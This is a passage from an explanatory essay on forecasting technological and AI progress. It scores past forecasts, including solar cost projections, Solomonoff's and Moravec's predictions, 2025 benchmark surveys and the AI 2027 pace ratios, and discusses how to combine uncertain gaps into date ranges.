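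Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 test forecasts, each using only six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They matched the larger errors by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next, which makes the band about 40% wider. At long horizons, costs also tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, though the evidence is weak up to 11 years ahead and comes from fewer technologies after that.

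The test somewhat favored the method. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that weren't clearly improving over their full records, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to leave out.

For solar panels, such a band gives a wide range of dates. Their price had been falling by about 10% a year, and Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Suppose the milestone is a price one-fifth of the 2013 level. The trend reaches it after 16 years. With their formula and their estimates for solar, the chance that the price is below the milestone is 10% after 8 years and 90% after about 41 years. The range is lopsided because after a run of bad shocks, or with a drift slower than the estimate, the price takes decades to fall that far.

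*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production grows. When one forecast was too optimistic, the other usually was too, by a similar amount. Agreement between two such forecasts is therefore weak evidence that either is right, and doesn't necessarily justify a narrower range.

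### Adding up gaps

Adding the medians of separate gaps usually gives too short a total, as it probably did for the superhuman coder. In the five-discovery example, the median wait for one discovery is 3.5 years, while the average is five because a few waits are very long. Five medians add up to 17 years, but the median for the whole project is 23, and the chance of finishing within 17 is 27%. Adding pessimistic estimates gives too long a total. Each discovery has a 10% chance of taking more than 11.5 years. Five waits of 11.5 years add up to 58, but the chance of the whole project taking that long is about 1%, because five such long waits rarely occur together.

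Long waits coincide more often if they share a cause. For instance, if training on easily checked tasks teaches AI little about vague ones, the gaps for feedback, large codebases and parallel projects could all be bigger than expected. If all five waits are always long or short together, the median total equals the sum of the medians, 17 years, and the range widens from 12–40 years to 3–58. If the pace doubles every five years, the range widens from 7–14 years to 2–16. Treating linked gaps as independent therefore makes a forecast look much more certain than it is.

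The practical way to handle this is simulation. In each run, the forecaster draws one value for each quantity the gaps share, such as the growth rate, and a size for each gap, then adds up the gaps and converts the total into years. After thousands of runs, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the results give the range.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* shows how much an assumed link between two rates of progress can affect a forecast. Its forecasters assumed that AI systems which improve quickly at coding also tend to improve quickly at research taste. Progress after full automation accelerated at least as sharply as in their older model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the link was right. He suggested that if automation comes late, companies will have accumulated enormous amounts of computation by then,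 which could make the next stage very fast as well.

### Allowing for mistakes in the model

A simulation includes only the uncertainties that its builders thought of. In December 2025, the model gave a median of late 2030 for an automated coder under Lifland's settings, but he put his own median at mid-2032. He expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found, and he thought a shortage of training data, which it didn't represent separately, might slow progress. His own range ran from mid-2027 at the 10th percentile to 2085 at the 90th, while the model's 90th percentile was 2062.

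He had done this before. The group's earlier model had forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he had set his own median at 2030 to allow for unknown errors. When the errors came to light, the later date looked better to him. He allowed less for unknown errors in the new model because the group had tested it more thoroughly.

Kokotajlo moved his model's median from 2029 to 2030 and widened the range in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

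Widening the range is easier to justify than moving the median. An unknown mistake could make a forecast too early or too late, so a forecaster needs a reason to move the median in one direction. Lifland had a reason to move it later, because people who build a model can easily overlook an obstacle. But by November 2026 the whole group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and that is a harder milestone than an automated coder. If they are right, the automated coder will arrive near the early end of Lifland's range or before it, and he will have moved the median in the wrong direction.

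A range should also cover the possibility that the trend itself breaks. The December 2025 forecast offers the rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. By that rule, a trend in time horizons that began in 2019 would continue for about six years after the forecast. Davidson criticises this kind of reasoning with the example of a building that has stood for a month. Nobody expects it to fall down in another month, because people know how long buildings last. The rule makes sense only when a trend's age is the main evidence about its future. For AI, the outlook for budgets, chips and research staff is better evidence.

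## Comparing the method with past forecasts

A forecaster who writes down the milestone, the number of steps left and the rate can later check each one. The date alone is a poor test because errors can cancel. Suppose someone expects a milestone to take ten doublings of seven months each, or 70 months. It actually takes 12 doublings of four months each, or 48 months, so the forecast was 22 months too late. But the forecaster also counted two doublings too few, and the correct count would have made the forecast 36 months too late.

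For forecasts of the form T = N × D, the errors multiply:

actual wait / forecast wait = (actual steps / forecast steps) × (actual doubling time / forecast doubling time)

In the example, that is 1.2 × 0.57 = 0.69. So a forecast can have the wrong count, the wrong rate, or both. It can also use the wrong milestone, so that a price or test score reaches the threshold on time but the event it was supposed to represent doesn't happen.

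Forecasters can check an estimated rate of progress within a year or two, but they can't check the estimated number of remaining steps until the milestone arrives. Most scores of AI forecasts so far therefore measure the accuracy of the estimated rate.

### Energy costs

Forecasts of energy costs are easier to score than forecasts of AI, because a price is a clear milestone and people record it every year. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts from experts and trend models with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The experts had given ranges for future costs in earlier surveys. To produce the model forecasts, the team went back to various past years and extended the costs known at the time, either by calendar year or by cumulative production.

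The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the actual cost nine times in ten, also contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. Similarly, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) write in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past expert forecasts often find them inaccurate and seriously overconfident.

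Both methods were too pessimistic, though, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six technologies are weaker evidence than six independent cases would be. The comparison also covers ten years at most, and Meng and colleagues caution against concluding that models usually beat experts.

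Forecasts of solar costs show how large an error in the rate can be. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams that model the economy and climate. On average, they projected a fall of 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

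| Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020 as a share of 2010 | Years for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77% | 26 |
| 6% (above every projection) | 54% | 11 |
| 10% (roughly the long-run trend) | 35% | 6.6 |
| 15% (actual) | 20% | 4.3 |

The average projection implied that the cost would fall to half its 2010 level in 2036. It did so around 2014. Extending the long-run trend, a decline of about 10% a year, would have given 2016 or 2017, which is still too late but by much less. Farmer and Lafond used roughly that trend in their solar forecast.

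The modelling teams would object that they were exploring scenarios, not making forecasts. Way and colleagues accept this, but point out that governments use the results to plan. They trace part of the error to limits that modellers had added by hand, such as a "floor" below which costs could never fall. Solar costs have repeatedly fallen below these floors. Assuming a limit without evidence for where it is can therefore make a forecast as wrong as assuming endless growth.

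When Way and colleagues tested their trend model on past data for solar, wind and batteries, most of the actual costs fell within its 95% ranges. But the model predicts cost from cumulative production, and they gave it the actual production figures. Someone forecasting a date has to predict production too, which this test didn't require.

The method also works only for technologies that are improving, and most aren't. Way and colleagues report that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Carbon capture, for instance, has become no cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. The method's good record on solar panels and batteries supports extending existing trends, but gives no reason to assume that a stalled technology will soon start improving.

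### Solomonoff's seven milestones

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of machine learning, made one of the earliest AI forecasts that can be checked stage by stage. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), milestone A is the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research began in earnest. Solomonoff described six more milestones and estimated the intervals between them. The dates below follow from his intervals, taking "a few years" as three.

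| Milestone | Solomonoff's interval | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| B: a general theory of problem solving | 2–25 years from 1985 | 1987–2010 |
| C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5–10 years after B | 1992–2020 |
| D: a machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | 5–10 years after B | 1992–2020 |
| E: problem solving near human level in chosen fields, such as mathematics | A few years after C and D | 1995–2023 |
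| F: the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E | 2005–2033 |
| G: many times that capacity | About 11 years after F | 2016–2044 |

For B he also gave an outer range of 1 to 50 years, which doesn't end until 2035.

Milestone D is the easiest to score. Language models can read almost any English text and answer questions about it, and they reached that point around the end of his range. C requires only that the machine do useful work on improving itself. AI systems were speeding up AI research at Anthropic by late 2026, so C has probably happened too, some years after 2020. There is a good case that AI has reached E in mathematics, but "near human level" is too vague to give a year.

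B, a general theory of problem solving, was due by 2010, and researchers still don't agree on one. Solomonoff called it the most critical bottleneck, and every later date depends on it, yet machines learned to read without it. Someone using his list in 2015 would have seen no sign of B and put D at least five years away and E several years after that, when language models were about to appear. His mistake was to count a step that turned out to be unnecessary, at least for what came next. A defender could answer that training large networks on huge amounts of data *is* the general theory, but in 1985 few people would have accepted that as an explanation of problem solving.

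The interval between F and G is the most mathematical part of the forecast, and it's still untested. Solomonoff assumed that the price of computation halves every four years with a human-sized research community, and proportionally faster as AI researchers join it. If c is the size of the community (with 1 as its human size), R is yearly spending on AI researchers as a share of what a full human-sized community of them would initially cost, and A is ln 2 / 4, then

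dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because the growth depends on c², c becomes infinite at a definite time. That time is 4.6 years away if R is 1, 11.1 if R is 0.1 and 21.5 if R is 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold multiplies the wait by less than five. Solomonoff warned that an infinity usually means the equations no longer hold, and claimed only that growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely.

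### Waiting for enough computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, measured the remaining steps in computing power. His adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were already powerful enough for human-level AI and that the field needed breakthroughs, which he jokingly counted as "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". That count gives no date because it doesn't include how often such breakthroughs occur. Moravec instead estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and asked when computers would match it.

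Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his answer changed:

| When | Operations a second for the brain | What would provide them | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A project like Apollo, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

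The date moved by more than four decades, mostly because he later assumed a much cheaper computer, and partly because he had underestimated the brain. In 1974 he found that transistor costs had been falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, raising the requirement from 1 trillion operations to 100 trillion adds ten years, and going from a project costing, say, $3 billion to a computer costing $1,000 adds about 32. Together, these changes move the date from 1984 to 2026, close to his last forecast.

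Moravec's dates also show why the rate must be the one researchers actually experience. Computers became far cheaper between the 1950s and 1990, but by his account AI researchers were still using machines that performed about a million operations a second, because their budgets shrank along with the price. Their computers got much faster only in the 1990s, reaching 100 million operations a second by mid-decade. Robots then began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances at speed.

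Moravec's forecast of human-level AI hardly changed between 1988 and 1995. In 1988 he apparently expected machines to surpass people in every important way within about 50 years, or by 2038. In a 1995 interview, quoted in Elon University's collection of past predictions, he expected robots as smart as people by 2040. People often say that he moved his forecast from 2010 to 2040, but the 2010 date was for hardware. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030.

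The hardware forecast was right. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million, and they performed more than 10 trillion operations a second. But human-level AI did not exist in 2004 or 2010. Anyone who had treated the supercomputer as the milestone would have predicted AI decades too early, even with the correct number of steps and rate of progress.

Moravec's and Solomonoff's forecasts also show that agreement between two forecasts can be weak evidence for either. Solomonoff guessed in 1985 that hardware matching a human brain cost $10 million, though he later added that this might be three to ten times too low. On Moravec's figures it cost at least $100 billion, because matching a brain took the equivalent of ten million computers costing tens of thousands of dollars each. Solomonoff assumed the price would halve every four years, while Moravec's dates require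 it to halve every 18 to 23 months. Although their starting prices differed by a factor of ten thousand and their halving times by at least a factor of two, both expected hardware matching a brain to cost $10,000 in the 2020s.

The target dates of several other well-known forecasts based on computing power have not yet arrived. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human level by 2029, and repeated the date in 2024. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 in a 2011 interview. These dates look much more plausible now than when they were made. But all these forecasters were extrapolating the same fall in the price of computation, so if they turn out to be right, their forecasts should count as closer to one success than to several independent ones.

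The comparison also depends on which old forecasts people remember. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) celebrates Moravec as someone who foresaw the present, and relays his view that the forecast is more or less on track. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the 20th century, which did not happen. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) says he has only seen people cite Good's paper for one paragraph, which defines the machine and predicts an "intelligence explosion". A fair test would start from every forecast made in some period, including the forgotten ones.

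### A year of AI progress

A 2025 survey avoids this problem because the forecasters answered before anyone knew who would be right. AI Digest asked 421 people to predict various measures of AI at the end of the year, and Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results. The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3 score where Epoch gives it, because o3's scores came out around the time the survey opened.

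| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
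| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. On Cybench, AI gained 47 points, while the median forecast was a gain of 27. Some forecasters who explained their answers had judged that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people.

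SWE-bench Verified is the only test on which forecasters were too optimistic. They expected scores to rise by about 16 points, but scores rose by nine. Epoch found this slightly puzzling, since it estimated that only 5–10% of the problems had errors. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it had audited had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. The 88% that forecasters predicted may therefore have been close to impossible to reach by legitimate means. If so, they were roughly right about the rate of progress but predicted a score above the highest achievable one.

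The revenue forecast had the largest error. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year the companies were earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, while revenue grew 4.8-fold from the true starting point. Measured in doublings, the outdated starting figure accounts for about 48% of the shortfall and the low growth forecast for the other 52%.

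The forecast's error also looks smaller when measured in time rather than money. Revenue at the end of 2025 was 1.9 times the forecast of $16 billion, a difference of 0.93 doublings. Revenue was doubling about every five months, so if growth was steady, it passed $16 billion in early August, about five months earlier than forecast.

The participants were mostly early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, which seriously limits what such surveys can show. People can agree about next year's test scores but disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about how many steps remain after the tests.

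In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about METR's time horizons. The panel's median forecast for the best 80% horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, the best was already 3 hours and 6 minutes. At METR's 131 days per doubling, the horizon would reach the panel's figure in another two and a half weeks, about seven months early, and would be about 11 hours at the end of the year. The size of the miss is uncertain because METR has trouble measuring horizons this long, but unless progress almost stopped in May, the panel underestimated the rate of progress.

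### How fast reality follows a scenario

*AI 2027* has been scored by its own writers with a *pace ratio*, which is the time the scenario allowed for a measure to reach its current level divided by the time it actually took. If AI takes 12 months to reach a score that the scenario placed nine months in, progress is moving at 75% of the scenario's pace. The writers combine the ratios for many measures.

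Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August 2026, the group put the figure at roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures they used and how they combined them. They update a forecast by dividing the scenario's entire wait by this ratio. In the scenario, an automated coder arrives about 20 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 75% of that pace it would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

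This is simple, and it makes forecasters commit to details that others can check. The weakness is that a ratio treats every delay as a slower pace. Suppose a scenario has some quantity starting at 2 and doubling every five months. In reality it starts at 1 but doubles just as fast. Reality is then always exactly five months behind:

| Months since publication | Actual level | When the scenario reached it | Pace ratio |
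|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | Month 5 | 50% |
| 20 | 16 | Month 15 | 75% |
| 50 | 1,024 | Month 45 | 90% |

Someone who calculated the ratio at month 10 would move a milestone from the scenario's month 30 to month 60, but it would actually arrive at month 35.

Something like this may have happened with *AI 2027*. A ratio of 65% after nine months means a delay of about three months. If the delay had stayed at three months, the ratio after 16 months would have been 81%, in the middle of the group's later range. The group also says it has lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping research when the scenario came out, which is an error in the starting level. These figures aren't enough to confirm the explanation, because the group dropped some older predictions between the two gradings, and progress may also have sped up. If the delay is fixed at three months, the forecast for the automated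 coder is March 2027 instead of mid-2027.

A pace ratio also covers only predictions that have a number. It can't include a miss like the merger of China's leading AI projects, which happens in mid-2026 in the scenario but, the group concedes, apparently hasn't happened in reality. The group itself chose the measures, estimated some of the values and graded the result, so an outsider's grading would be worth more, even with the same method. To its credit, the group also published the unflattering results, including that its largest error was its prediction about public concern over AI.

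In November 2026, the group inferred a speed-up in research far larger than its August model had predicted, which suggests an error in the opposite direction. If that estimate is right, the method, which had shown reality running slower than the scenario, missed an acceleration three months before the group noticed it. Pace ratios measure the average speed since publication, so they respond slowly when the speed changes.

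### Rising scores and a later date

Between 2025 and 2026, the crowd forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the arrival of "weakly general AI" moved to a later date, even though benchmark scores were rising fast. These two trends look inconsistent if each gain in a benchmark score is a step towards the milestone.

Part of the explanation may be that each year without the event rules out the earliest dates, so the median of the remaining dates moves later even if nobody changes their mind. If the median moves four months later over a year, the forecast wait has still shortened by eight months.

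The date also depends on the question's definition, which requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including a demanding Turing test and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Better scores in coding or mathematics don't satisfy either of those two requirements. AI companies also have little reason to enter one system for the full set, so the date partly depends on when someone decides to run the tests.

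Counting steps by benchmarks is therefore safest when the milestone consists of those benchmarks. Otherwise, a forecaster can list the requirements that the best systems still fail and estimate a date for each. The milestone can't arrive until the last requirement is met, however quickly the average score is rising.
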